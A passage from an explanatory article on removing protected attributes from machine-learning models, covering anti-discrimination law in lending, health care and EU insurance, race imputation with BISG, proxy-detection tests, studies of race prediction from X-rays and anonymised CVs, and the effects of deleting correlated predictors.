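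Lenders still have reasons to test for disparate impact. The Supreme Court has recognized disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and some state laws also allow them. Employers can face the same kind of claim under the Civil Rights Act.

### The ban on asking

Many American lenders could not run the test from their own records, because they are generally not allowed to ask for the information. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids creditors to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The largest exception is for home loans, where lenders must request certain demographic information so that regulators can monitor them. A lender may also ask in order to test its own compliance, but it must tell applicants that answering is optional and that the law forbids using the answer against them.

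In a Federal Reserve (2003) memo, staff recommended keeping the ban because lenders who lack the information are less able to discriminate. Many consumer groups wanted lenders to record the information, and preferably be required to, so that others could check their decisions. The Federal Reserve, which was then responsible for Regulation B, kept the ban and added the exception for self-tests.

A ban on collecting applicants' race gives loan officers less opportunity to discriminate deliberately. But a model trained on thousands of past loans can infer race from correlated variables, so the ban then mainly prevents the lender from finding out what the model has learned.

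### Health care in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers both software and paper triage flowcharts, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify the tools they use that take a protected attribute as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

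The rule does not ban race as an input, so a hospital can keep a calculator that uses race if it has examined the risk and can justify the use. If race is removed from a tool, the hospital no longer has to look for that tool, although the general ban on discrimination still applies to it. The required search would therefore not find a race-blind model that misses more recurrences among Hispanic patients, like the one Khor and colleagues tested.

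Enforcement is uncertain. In 2025 the American College of Radiology noted that the health department (HHS) had removed several online compliance resources and undergone a major reorganisation. That October, a federal court struck down the parts of the 2024 rule that extended sex discrimination to include gender identity, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. The duties on decision tools therefore appear to have survived.

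### Insurance and sensitive data in the European Union

A 2004 EU directive on equal treatment of men and women barred insurers from using sex to set different premiums or benefits for individuals. It let member states make an exception where accurate statistics showed that sex was a decisive risk factor. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged the exception, and in March 2011 the EU's Court of Justice declared it invalid from 21 December 2012. Since that date, insurers have not been allowed to charge men and women different prices for new contracts because of their sex.

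The directive restricts how the use of sex affects individual prices, whereas Regulation B restricts which variables a model can use. The directive therefore seems to allow the discrimination-free price, which uses sex in training and then averages the male and female predictions with the same weights for every customer. Guidelines that the European Commission issued after the ruling allow insurers to keep collecting data on customers' sex for purposes such as calculating reserves. The guidelines also allow features that correlate with sex, such as a car's engine size, if those features are risk factors in their own right.

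The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing special categories of data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, except on specific grounds. The AI Act of 2024 added a ground that lets developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, process this data to detect and correct bias.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended this permission to developers of other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Its preamble says that any of them can introduce bias, for example through a scoring tool that assesses applications for public permits. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The Commission had proposed allowing the processing where necessary, but the final text kept the requirement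 that it be strictly necessary. The same law postponed many duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The permission has six conditions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* reproduces:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough for the task.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and applies strong security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
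- It controls and documents who has access.
- It does not let other parties have the data.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- It records why the processing was strictly necessary.

Some of these conditions make auditing harder. The ban on sharing appears to prevent an organisation from sending the data to an outside auditor. An organisation that deletes the data after one correction can't use them to check next year's model. Sex and age are not special categories, so an insurer that tests its prices by sex needs to meet only the ordinary data-protection rules.

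### Keeping the attribute apart from the model

Where an organisation may hold the attribute but not use it in decisions, it can store the attribute separately and use it only for testing. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Store the attribute in its own table, with a random record key and no other columns.
2. Give the developers the main table, which contains the key, the features and the outcome but no names or protected attributes.
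3. Train the model, choose the threshold and score people whom the model has not seen.
4. Have a separate audit team join the scores to the attributes by key and calculate the selection rate, calibration, error rates and net benefit for each group.
5. Report group results to the developers, not individual records.

This gives the organisation evidence that the attribute was not an input to the model, and lets it check how the model treats each group. If the audit finds a problem, the developers can look for another model that performs about as well with a smaller gap between groups, still without using the attribute as an input.

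The audit covers only people who disclosed the attribute, and they may differ from those who did not. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* gives the example of job applicants who withhold their gender because the other gender dominates the field. If the model treats these applicants differently, an audit of the remaining records could miss it.

### Inferring an attribute that nobody recorded

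When an organisation has no record of race, it can estimate it. A common American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), developed by the research organisation RAND. It combines census figures on the racial make-up of surnames and neighbourhoods:

P(g | surname, area) ∝ P(g | surname) · P(area | g)

Here g is a group, P(g | surname) is the share of people with that surname who belong to it, and P(area | g) is the share of the group that lives in the area. The symbol ∝ means that the results must be rescaled to add up to 1.

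Suppose there are two groups, and 70% of people with the applicant's surname belong to the first and 30% to the second. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 10,000 members of the first group and 8 in every 10,000 members of the second. Multiplying each group's surname share by its neighbourhood rate gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the address raises the probability that the applicant belongs to the second group from 30% to 2.4 / (0.7 + 2.4), or 77%.

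Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) assumes that, within each racial group, surname and address are unrelated. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) reports that the method also works poorly for people who change their surname after marrying someone of another race, and that the CFPB used it in a 2013 discrimination case against Ally Financial, a car lender.

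The legal status of such estimates is now unclear. During the 2026 rule change, several commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep using proxy analysis to check their compliance with ECOA. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

### Fair by the imputed attribute, unfair by the true one

Suppose two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and a lender approves 70% of the first and 50% of the second. The true selection-rate gap is 20 percentage points. An auditor who has only inferred group labels will measure a different gap, which may be too large or too small depending on which applicants are mislabeled.

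In the first case, the method mislabels a random 20% of each group. The people it labels as the first group are then 80% true members and 20% members of the second group, so their approval rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%. The rate for the other label is 54%, so the measured gap is 12 points.

In the second case, the method labels everyone in the first group correctly but recognises only half of the second group, the 500 who live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to that group. The lender approves 40% of these 500 and 60% of the other 500, who live in mixed and richer areas. The auditor measures approval rates of 40% for the second group and 66.7% for everyone else, an apparent gap of 26.7 points.

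Now suppose that the lender raises approvals among people labelled as the second group until the measured gap is zero.

| Errors in the label | True gap | Measured gap | True gap after the lender closes the measured one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% of each group | 20 | 12 | 12.8 |
| Half of the second group mislabelled, mostly the better-off | 20 | 26.7 | 6.7 |

In both cases the audit now shows no gap, but one remains. With random errors, the extra 12 points reach 80% of the second group and 20% of the first, so they close only 7.2 points of the true gap. In the other case, the lender does nothing for the 500 people the method failed to recognise.

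The second kind of error is a particular danger with BISG, because address affects both the label and, through income and wealth, the decision. Instead of guessing a single group for each applicant, an auditor can count the applicant in the earlier example as 0.77 of a member of the second group. This gives the right gap if the probabilities are accurate and if, among people with the same surname and area, group membership is unrelated to approval. If members of the second group are approved less often than others with the same surname and area, the weighted estimate of the gap is too small.

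### What studies of imputation error report

An inference method's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how useful it is for an audit. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* describes earlier experiments in which Awasthi and colleagues inferred an attribute with several types of model, all between 82% and 85% accurate. The resulting fairness measurements were still distorted to different degrees, because the models misclassified different people.

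The 2025 study tested whether an inferred attribute is good enough for reducing bias. It applied six bias-reduction methods to three datasets and varied the accuracy of the inferred gender or race. It did this by simulation on two datasets and by training different inference models on the third, which came from social media. When the inferred attribute was reasonably accurate, the methods produced fairer results than the best ordinary model, with similar balanced accuracy. The disparate impact remover, which adjusts the features so that their distributions match across groups, was the least sensitive to errors in the inferred attribute.

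This result is less encouraging for an organisation with no true labels. The researchers could check their results because they had the true attributes, but a lender with only inferred ones could not tell whether its own errors were harmless. The theory from Generali Lince and colleagues suggests a better way to use a noisy label, which is to treat it as one more feature and use the probability of true group membership given all the features, instead of assuming the label is correct. But estimating that probability well requires some people whose true group is known.

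Some methods use no demographic labels. They train the model to do better on the people for whom it makes the largest errors, assuming that disadvantaged groups are among them. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* points out that those people may simply be hard to classify, and that the model can become very sensitive to outliers.

Asking a random sample of applicants for their race and ethnicity is often the better option where the law permits it, as it does for American lenders under the self-test exception. If 150 people in the sample belong to the smaller group and about half of them were approved, the group's approval rate is known to within about 8 percentage points. That can reveal a large gap but not a small one. The same sample also shows how often BISG is wrong and for whom.

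## Finding proxies and deciding what to do with them

An auditor can estimate race from surnames and addresses, and a model trained without race can infer it from other features even if no one intends it to. An analyst can measure how much information about a deleted attribute remains in the data by trying to predict it from the remaining columns, if the attribute is known for at least a sample of people.

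### Predicting the removed attribute

The basic check is a reconstruction test:

1. Take the features that the blind model will use, without the outcome.
2. Train a flexible model, such as boosted trees, to predict the removed attribute from them.
3. Calculate the AUC on people the model has not seen.

An AUC near 1 means the remaining features identify the group almost perfectly, so deleting the column changes almost nothing, as the averaging formula showed. An AUC near 0.5 means this model found no proxies, although a better one might.

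Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, ran this test on seven public datasets. To measure how proxies behave under label bias, they also changed some of the disadvantaged group's positive outcomes to negative in the training data, trained blind models on the result, and tested them on unaltered data. The last three columns show the gap in sensitivity between the groups.

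| Dataset and removed attribute | Reconstruction AUC | Gap, no labels changed | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 1.00 | 1 point | 9 | 48 |
| Income in the 1994 US census (Adult), marital status | 0.99 | 36 | 43 | 63 |
| Crime rates of US communities, ethnicity | 0.98 | 33 | 39 | 67 |
| Income in the 1994 US census (Adult), sex | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
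| Photos of skin conditions, skin type | 0.89 | 9 | 16 | 28 |
| German credit records, age | 0.79 | 7 | 10 | 25 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS), race | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |
| Employment in recent US census data (Folktables), ethnicity | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |

When every label was changed, the four largest gaps were in the four rows with an AUC above 0.9. Strong proxies let a blind model learn the false outcomes for the disadvantaged group alone. If the proxies are weak, the model can't separate the groups, so the false outcomes lower its predictions for everyone and the gap grows much less. A high reconstruction AUC is therefore most worrying when the analyst also doubts the recorded outcomes. Ceccon and colleagues then deleted the feature most correlated with the attribute, which greatly reduced the gaps for marital status in the Adult data but made almost no difference in Folktables, where the proxies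 were already weak.

The test shows what a blind model could infer, which may be more than the model uses. The AUC is also an average over everyone, so it can be low even when one value of one feature reveals the attribute for a few people.

### One revealing value

Suppose 300 of 10,000 loan applicants belong to a small group. One hundred applicants list a certain association on their forms, and 40 of them belong to the group. Listing the association has a correlation of only 0.22 with group membership and predicts it with an AUC of 0.56. But group members are about 22 times as likely as other applicants to list it, and a flexible model can treat those 100 applicants differently from everyone else.

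Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a "distributional proxy test" for this problem. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending company, which funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as the separate categories of an occupation column or ten equal slices of an income column. In each region it finds the share of people who belong to the group, and it flags the feature if the highest share reaches

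T = Bp / (1 − p + Bp)

Here p is the group's base rate, or share of everyone in the data, and B is the strength of evidence the analyst requires, expressed as the ratio of group members' probability of having a value in that region to other people's. The formula comes from Bayes' rule. The odds that a random person belongs to the group are p / (1 − p), evidence of strength B multiplies those odds by B, and T is the result converted back to a share.

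With B = 19, T is 9.5 / (0.5 + 9.5) = 0.95 for a group that makes up half the data and 0.57 / (0.97 + 0.57), or about 0.37, for a group that makes up 3%. In the example, 40% of the people who list the association are in the group, so the test flags the feature even though most of them are not. A fixed threshold of 95% would not have flagged it, because that threshold requires B to be about 614 for a 3% group. For a group that makes up 80% of the data, it requires only 4.75.

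Sharma compared the test with correlation, AUC and other measures of average association on simulated data in which the group made up 20% of the records. In one feature, group members were concentrated in a narrow band in the middle of the range. The group's highest share was 86%, above the threshold of 83%, but the feature's correlation with the group was 0.02 and its AUC was 0.52.

In the Adult data, all but one of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband" were men, which helps explain the high AUC for sex in the table above. Of the 75 people born in Haiti, 96% were Black, yet birth in Haiti had an AUC of 0.50 for predicting race. Mutual information, a common measure of average association, can also identify the wrong value as the strongest proxy. Membership of the Asian and Pacific Islander group had higher mutual information with birth in the United States than with birth in the Philippines,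 China or India, because US birth made membership less likely for a very large number of people.

Using narrow regions helps detect small pockets but produces more false alarms. The highest of many noisy shares also tends to be too high, so Sharma recommends comparing a cautious lower estimate with T. Estimated group labels, such as those from BISG, pull every region's share towards the base rate, so the analyst has to lower T to compensate. This correction fails for postcodes because BISG has already used the address to guess the group.

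Choosing B requires judgement, and 19 is only an illustration. Sharma suggests setting B based on features the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, which differ between racial groups. This is convenient for lenders, but it makes current practice the standard for judging new features.

### Delete, keep or adjust

The analyst can delete a flagged feature, keep it and record why, or change its values so that they reveal less about the attribute it is a proxy for. Deleting is the usual response, and any loss in predictive performance is easy to measure by training the model with and without the feature.

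Sharma's example of a feature worth changing is the length of a person's credit history. It helps to predict repayment, but a 40-year history reveals that the applicant is not young, and American lenders may use age only within limits. Recording every history longer than, say, 20 years as 20 would hide the most revealing values while keeping the difference between a one-year and a ten-year history.

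Sharma's "feature adjuster" automates this kind of change. A neural network or a set of boosted trees uses a person's unflagged features to calculate a correction to add to the flagged one. Training rewards corrections that lower the highest group share in any region and penalises large corrections. The method needs group labels for training but not for scoring new applicants.

The main test on real data used Californian census records from 2018 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Education was the flagged feature, because people without a high-school diploma were unusually likely to belong to the census category "some other race", which made up 11.7% of the data. Deleting education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887.

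| Version of the education feature | Highest group share | AUC gained over deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | 0.0102 |
| Light adjustment | 24.0% | 0.0091 |
| Medium adjustment | 16.1% | 0.0079 |
| Heavy adjustment | 14.0% | 0.0052 |
| Random noise added instead | 25.6% | 0.0011 |
| Deleted | 11.4% | 0 |

These adjustments, made by the neural network, kept between 51% and 89% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. Deletion would have lost little accuracy, though, and education barely qualified as a proxy. Sharma used B = 3 here, which gives a threshold of 28%. With B = 19 the threshold would have been about 72%, and education would not have been flagged. In the simulations, deleting flagged features that predicted the outcome well would have lost more, between 0.042 and 0.051 of AUC, and adjustment kept 68% to 90% of that.

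A more basic objection is that a flexible enough model could undo the correction and recover the original value, because the correction is a fixed function of other features that the model also uses. The columns together carry as much information about the group after the adjustment as before, and a good enough reconstruction test would give the same AUC. Capping credit histories at 20 years, by contrast, discards information, because histories of 25 and 40 years both become 20.

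Sharma acknowledges that the method deals only with what one feature reveals by itself, and that its legal status is unsettled. The experiments measured accuracy and group shares, so they don't show whether adjustment would change who gets a loan.

### Why nobody can delete every proxy

The Alan Turing Institute's *Attribute Removal (Fairness Through Unawareness)*, a short guide to the technique, says that finding every proxy is practically impossible, especially in data with many features. One reason is that many weak proxies can together predict the group well. Suppose a table has many features that are independent and normally distributed within each group, and each averages 0.2 standard deviations higher in one group than in the other. The AUC for predicting the group from k of them is Φ(0.2 × √(k/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

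| Number of features | Reconstruction AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 0.92 |

Members of the group with higher values are only about 1.4 times as likely as others to be in the top tenth of any one feature, so the distributional test would not flag any single feature, even at B = 3. Deleting 75 of the 100 features would still leave an AUC of 0.76 for predicting group membership, and the model would lose whatever those features contributed to predicting the outcome.

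### Proxies that also predict the outcome for other reasons

Some proxies are measurements that a model needs. In *Bias in vital signs?* (2025), Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues trained models to predict the recorded race of intensive-care patients from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and oxygen saturation. They used 844 Black and 844 white patients with similar ages, diagnoses and severity of illness, and their best model had an AUC of 0.74. Doctors need these vital signs to treat patients, and so does a model that predicts whether patients will deteriorate.

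Velichkovska and colleagues then used SHAP values and found that the most influential measurement for predicting race was oxygen saturation from a pulse oximeter, a device that reads it through the skin and that earlier research had found to be affected by skin colour. A model with heart rate, breathing rate and oximeter readings had an AUC of 0.72 for predicting race. Replacing the oximeter readings with readings from an arterial line lowered the AUC to 0.60. The better remedy is a more accurate device or a correction for its error, because deleting oxygen saturation would remove a clinical warning sign along with the bias.

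A US Federal Reserve definition, which Sharma discusses, counts a feature as a proxy only if it predicts the outcome entirely through its association with the group. Sharma rejects this definition because the same feature can then be a proxy for one outcome and not for another. But that dependence on the outcome is useful for deciding whether to delete a feature. In the linear model from earlier, the blind weight on X was b + gd, where b is the effect of X within a group and gd comes from using X to guess the group. If b is zero, deleting X loses only that guess. If b is 2, deleting X raises the added squared error from 0.45 to at least 4.06.

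Where the law allows it, the analyst can estimate b by fitting the aware model once as a diagnostic. The estimate is reliable only if the outcome column measures what it is meant to measure. For instance, past arrests predict future arrests within every group partly because police keep patrolling the same neighbourhoods. If b is large and the outcome is sound, the feature is a good candidate for keeping, with the estimate recorded as the reason.

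### What importance scores leave out

Analysts sometimes check a blind model by looking at its feature importance, but these scores can't include a column that the model never received. Suppose that X has no effect within either group (b = 0), that g = 1.5 and that d = 0.2. The blind model's weight on X is then 0.3. X receives all the importance, although it predicts the outcome only because of its correlation with the removed attribute.

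A protected attribute can have low importance in a model trained with it even when other columns are strong proxies for it. When several columns carry the same information, the model can spread its reliance among them, so each one looks minor. *Why Removing Features Isn't Enough* (Mervič, 2023), a tutorial for the data-mining program Orange, gives an example from the Adult data. Sex was the second least important feature for predictions, yet a logistic regression could predict it from the other columns with high accuracy, and hiding the protected attribute left the gaps between groups much the same.

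Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, describes a more useful way to read the scores. The analyst calculates each person's SHAP values and trains a second model to predict the person's group from them. An AUC near 0.5 means that features contribute to the first model's predictions in similar ways in both groups. Unlike the reconstruction test, this test ignores proxies that the first model does not use, because their SHAP values are zero. However, it can't distinguish a proxy from a real cause. If a feature differs between the groups, its SHAP values will too, even if it affects the outcome in the same way in both.

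### Medical images

Neural networks can predict race from chest X-rays, which have no race column to delete and from which radiologists generally believed they could not tell a patient's race. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that networks predicted patients' self-reported race with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training images. Age, sex, disease and body size did not account for this, since models that used those variables without the image reached AUCs of only about 0.65.

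They also looked for a part of the image that an analyst could remove. One ninth of the image usually worked almost as well as the whole. Covering the areas that seemed to matter most still left an AUC of at least 0.67, and predictions from images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels were better than chance.

Later research has partly explained the result. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) cites work showing that the spread of grey levels is enough to predict race, and that technical settings such as the angle of the X-ray contribute a lot. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of white and Asian patients, also attributes most of the ability to predict race to non-biological differences. For ultrasound videos of the heart, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that race predictions were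 less accurate and transferred poorly between institutions. Differences in equipment can't fully explain the result, because Gichoya and colleagues still found the signal in images from a single hospital and a single type of machine.

A network that can learn to predict race from images does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to recognise diseases, froze it, and tested how well its internal features predicted race. The AUC was about 0.64, far below the AUCs of networks trained to recognise race. They then tried two ways of removing information from the images before training.

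| Preparation of the image | Race AUC, new hospital data | Disease AUC, new hospital data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Blank out everything except the lungs and a margin | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Crop to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |

Blanking out the surroundings hid the patient's race better than cropping did, but it made diagnosis worse. Cropping barely worsened diagnosis. On images from the original source, neither method much changed how well the features predicted race. Cropping narrowed the average gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups from 0.078 to 0.068 on the new data, but slightly widened it on the original source.

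Diagnostic gaps are well documented, but their cause is less clear. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, and that its gaps were larger than those of radiologists. Sutariya and Petersen cite research in which such gaps tended to disappear after adjusting for age, sex and the mix of diseases. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) traces the differences across 117 chest X-ray models to using one decision threshold for everyone. If that is right, hiding race from the model would not close the gaps.

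The tests for hidden attributes also need checking. *ShortKit-ML* combines 13 methods for detecting such shortcuts in image models, and three of them gave a false positive every time on data that contained no shortcut.

### CVs with the names removed

Language models that screen job applications raise the same problem, because details in a CV other than the name can reveal a candidate's race. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), four language models guessed the race of invented candidates. They identified Black candidates in 45.8% of answers when given only the name and title, and in at least 98.5% when given the full application, which also listed affiliations and languages.

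Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested language models on CVs without names. They wrote 100 CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore, then made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups, while keeping the qualifications the same. The models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.93 to 1.00 and gender with scores of 0.91 to 0.98.

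Almost all the information about ethnicity came from the languages line. Removing it lowered one model's F1 score for ethnicity from 0.97 to 0.13. Information about gender was spread across several lines, like the weak proxies in the arithmetic above. The F1 score for gender was 0.47 with only languages listed and rose to 0.77 with activities added, then 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies.

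Tan and colleagues also asked 18 models to choose between each version and the same CV without the added lines. The win rates of the most and least favoured groups differed by about 6.5 percentage points on average. Chinese men usually came first, and Indian candidates did worst. Asking the models to explain their choices did not reliably reduce these differences. A hobby such as robotics could be a fair sign of skill, but when only the stated language differed, the version associated with Chinese candidates still won most often in all four models tested. The added details were deliberately stereotypical, and real CVs may contain weaker cues.

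Deleting a name can also come too late, after it has influenced the rest of the text. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, had language models write German CVs from 30 anonymous job-seeker profiles, pairing each profile with 40 different names. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with gender-neutral forms. A simple classifier based on word frequencies still predicted the gender of the original name, with an AUC of 0.90 for CVs written by GPT-4o-mini and 0.915 for those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The main clue was the word *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral term for a specialist, which the models used more often for women. Classifiers could barely tell whether the original name was Turkish or German, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54.

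Since the profiles were identical, the difference came from the writing model's response to the name. Leininger and colleagues suggest that applicants leave their names out of the prompt, which removes the information before it can affect the text. They stress that recovering gender does not prove that an employer's system would discriminate.

Removing names does not have a consistent effect on scores. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some language models scored CVs lower with names than without them, and others scored them higher.

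Sharma suggests extending the adjuster to text. A classifier would flag revealing inputs, and a second step would rewrite them, for example from a dialect into standard English. Researchers have done little to check whether this rewriting preserves the meaning. A paired test like Tan and colleagues' is more practical for now. The employer changes one cue at a time in otherwise identical CVs and counts how many decisions change, so it can measure the cue's effect without having to remove it.

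## Removing correlated predictors

An analyst who deletes a correlated predictor wants a smaller table and expects the remaining columns to retain the deleted column's information. The analyst is relying on proxies, which are a problem when the goal is to remove information. Whether a remaining column can replace the deleted one depends on how the outcome relates to both, and the correlation between the two columns does not show this.

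### The correlation filter

Most analysts use a simple filter:

1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of features.
2. List the pairs whose correlation, ignoring its sign, is above a cut-off.
3. Delete one feature from each of those pairs.

*Enhancing Psychologists' Understanding through Explainable Deep Learning Framework for ADHD Diagnosis* (2026) uses a correlation cut-off of 0.95 and gives the usual reason that highly correlated features may contain similar information and keeping both may harm performance and interpretation. Other researchers use cut-offs as low as 0.7. None of the three steps uses the outcome, so analysts often run the filter on the whole table before splitting it. Doing so causes more damage with filters that use the outcome.

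Comparing features in pairs can miss exact redundancy. Suppose a table lists wages, other income and their total, and that wages and other income are independent and have equal variance. Each correlates with the total at only about 0.71, so a filter with a cut-off of 0.8 keeps all three, although any one of them can be calculated exactly from the other two.

### Variance inflation

The variance inflation factor detects such cases. The analyst regresses one feature on all the others, takes the R-squared of that regression and calculates

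variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R-squared)

Collinearity multiplies the variance of a feature's estimated coefficient by the variance inflation factor, so the standard error grows by the factor's square root. The factor is 1 for a feature that is uncorrelated with the others and infinite for total income, which the other features predict exactly (R-squared is 1). Many analysts treat a factor above 10 as a warning.

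If two standardised predictors correlate at 0.95, regressing one on the other gives an R-squared of 0.9025. The variance inflation factor is then 1 / (1 − 0.9025) = 10.3, which makes the standard errors of their coefficients 3.2 times larger than if the predictors were uncorrelated. With 100 rows and a noise variance of 1, each standard error is 0.32 instead of 0.10, so the estimate of a coefficient whose true value is 1 could fall anywhere between about 0.4 and 1.6.

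The two estimates err in opposite directions, because a model that gives X1 too much weight fits the data almost as well if it gives X2 too little. The standard error is 0.10 for their sum and 0.63 for their difference. X1 and X2 usually move together, so predictions on similar data depend mostly on the sum of the estimates, and a high variance inflation factor reduces the accuracy of those predictions only slightly.

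This reassurance applies to linear models with a reasonable number of rows. *Performance and Interpretability Comparisons of Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* (Liu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) used simulated datasets of 50,000 and 500,000 rows and found that correlation among predictors increased both the bias and the variance of predictions from boosted trees and neural networks. This is a reason to check for collinearity, but it does not show that deleting a column fixes the problem.

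### The same correlation, two different losses

Suppose the outcome is either the sum of the two predictors or their difference, plus noise:

Y = X1 + X2 or Y = X1 − X2

When the analyst deletes X2, the weight on X1 changes by 0.95 times the weight on X2, because the best prediction of X2 from X1 is 0.95 × X1. This is the same omitted-variable formula that applies to protected attributes. The weight on X1 rises from 1 to 1.95 when the outcome is the sum X1 + X2, and falls from 1 to 0.05 when it is the difference X1 − X2.

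The model loses the part of X2 that X1 cannot predict, which has a variance of 1 − 0.9025 = 0.0975. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove the general rule for linear models that deleting a feature increases the expected squared error by the feature's squared weight times the variance that the other features can't explain.

| | Y = X1 + X2 | Y = X1 − X2 |
|---|---|---|
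| Variance of the signal | 3.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight on X1 after deleting X2 | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| Signal variance lost | 0.0975 | 0.0975 |
| Share of the signal lost | 2.5% | 97.5% |

The correlation between the predictors is 0.95 in both columns of the table, so the filter deletes X2 either way. Real outcomes can depend on the difference between two correlated predictors. For example, a patient's weight today correlates very strongly with their weight a year ago, but a doctor looking for serious illness may care most about the change. A filter would delete one of the two weights, so the model could no longer detect the weight loss.

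Deleting X2 also has a benefit, because the model has one fewer coefficient to estimate. Each estimated coefficient adds roughly the noise variance divided by the number of rows to the average squared error. With a noise variance of 1 and 100 rows, that is 0.01, far less than the 0.0975 that deletion adds. Deletion would improve predictions only with fewer than about 10 rows, or fewer than about 100 if the noise variance were 10. In general, deleting a predictor improves predictions when its coefficient's true size is smaller than the coefficient's standard error.

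### When the correlation changes

The reduced model for the sum predicts 1.95 × X1, which works only while X2 stays close to X1. If the two correlate at 0.3 in new data, the model's error, X2 − 0.95 × X1, has a variance of 1 + 0.9025 − 1.9 × 0.3 = 1.33. The added squared error therefore rises from about 0.10 to 1.33, just over half of the signal variance in the new data.

| Correlation in new data | Added error, model trained without X2 at 0.95 | Added error, model retrained without X2 on the new data |
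|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 1.33 | 0.91 |

When the correlation is 0.3, retraining reduces the error by 0.42. The remaining 0.91 comes from the missing column, and more data on X1 won't reduce it.

A full model with weights of exactly 1 and 1 would add no error at any correlation, as long as the true weights stayed the same in the new setting. If the weights are estimated from 100 training rows, the added error rises from 0.02 to about 0.15 when X1 and X2 become less correlated, because the poorly estimated difference between the weights then has more effect on the predictions. With ten rows, it would rise to about 1.5, which is worse than the reduced model. Whether deletion helps or harms on new data therefore depends on the amount of training data.

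### What the kept column stands for

After the deletion, the weight of 1.95 on X1 is the expected change in Y when X1 rises by one unit and X2 rises with it as usual. Raising X1 alone by one unit would raise Y by only 1. When Y is the difference between the two variables, the weight of 0.05 makes X1 look unimportant, but raising it alone by one unit would still raise Y by 1.

In *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features*, Salih (2025) shows on real data that a correlated feature can stand in for one that has been removed, by repeatedly deleting the top-ranked feature and refitting the model. A linear regression that predicted the quality of 4,898 wines from their chemistry had an R-squared of 0.292, and alcohol ranked highest. Removing alcohol lowered R-squared only to 0.264, and density became the top feature. Removing density as well lowered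 it to 0.145. Alcohol makes wine less dense, so density probably stood in for much of alcohol's effect in the second model. Someone who saw only that model might have concluded that density itself makes a wine good.

Among 24,000 people in a diabetes survey, deleting the top-ranked feature, general health, also lowered a logistic regression's F1 score only slightly, from 0.732 to 0.722. Salih scored each model on the rows used to train it, so the figures measure fit, not performance on new cases. They still show that a small loss after deletion doesn't mean the deleted feature was unimportant.

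An analyst who removes correlated predictors should keep a list of which dropped columns each remaining column represents. If density was dropped because it correlates with alcohol, for example, "alcohol, also representing density" is a more accurate chart label than "alcohol".

### Shuffling a feature or refitting without it

Permutation importance and drop-and-refit importance are very different when features correlate. Permutation importance is the rise in error after an analyst shuffles one column in the test data without retraining the model. Drop-and-refit importance is the rise in error after the analyst deletes the column and trains a new model.

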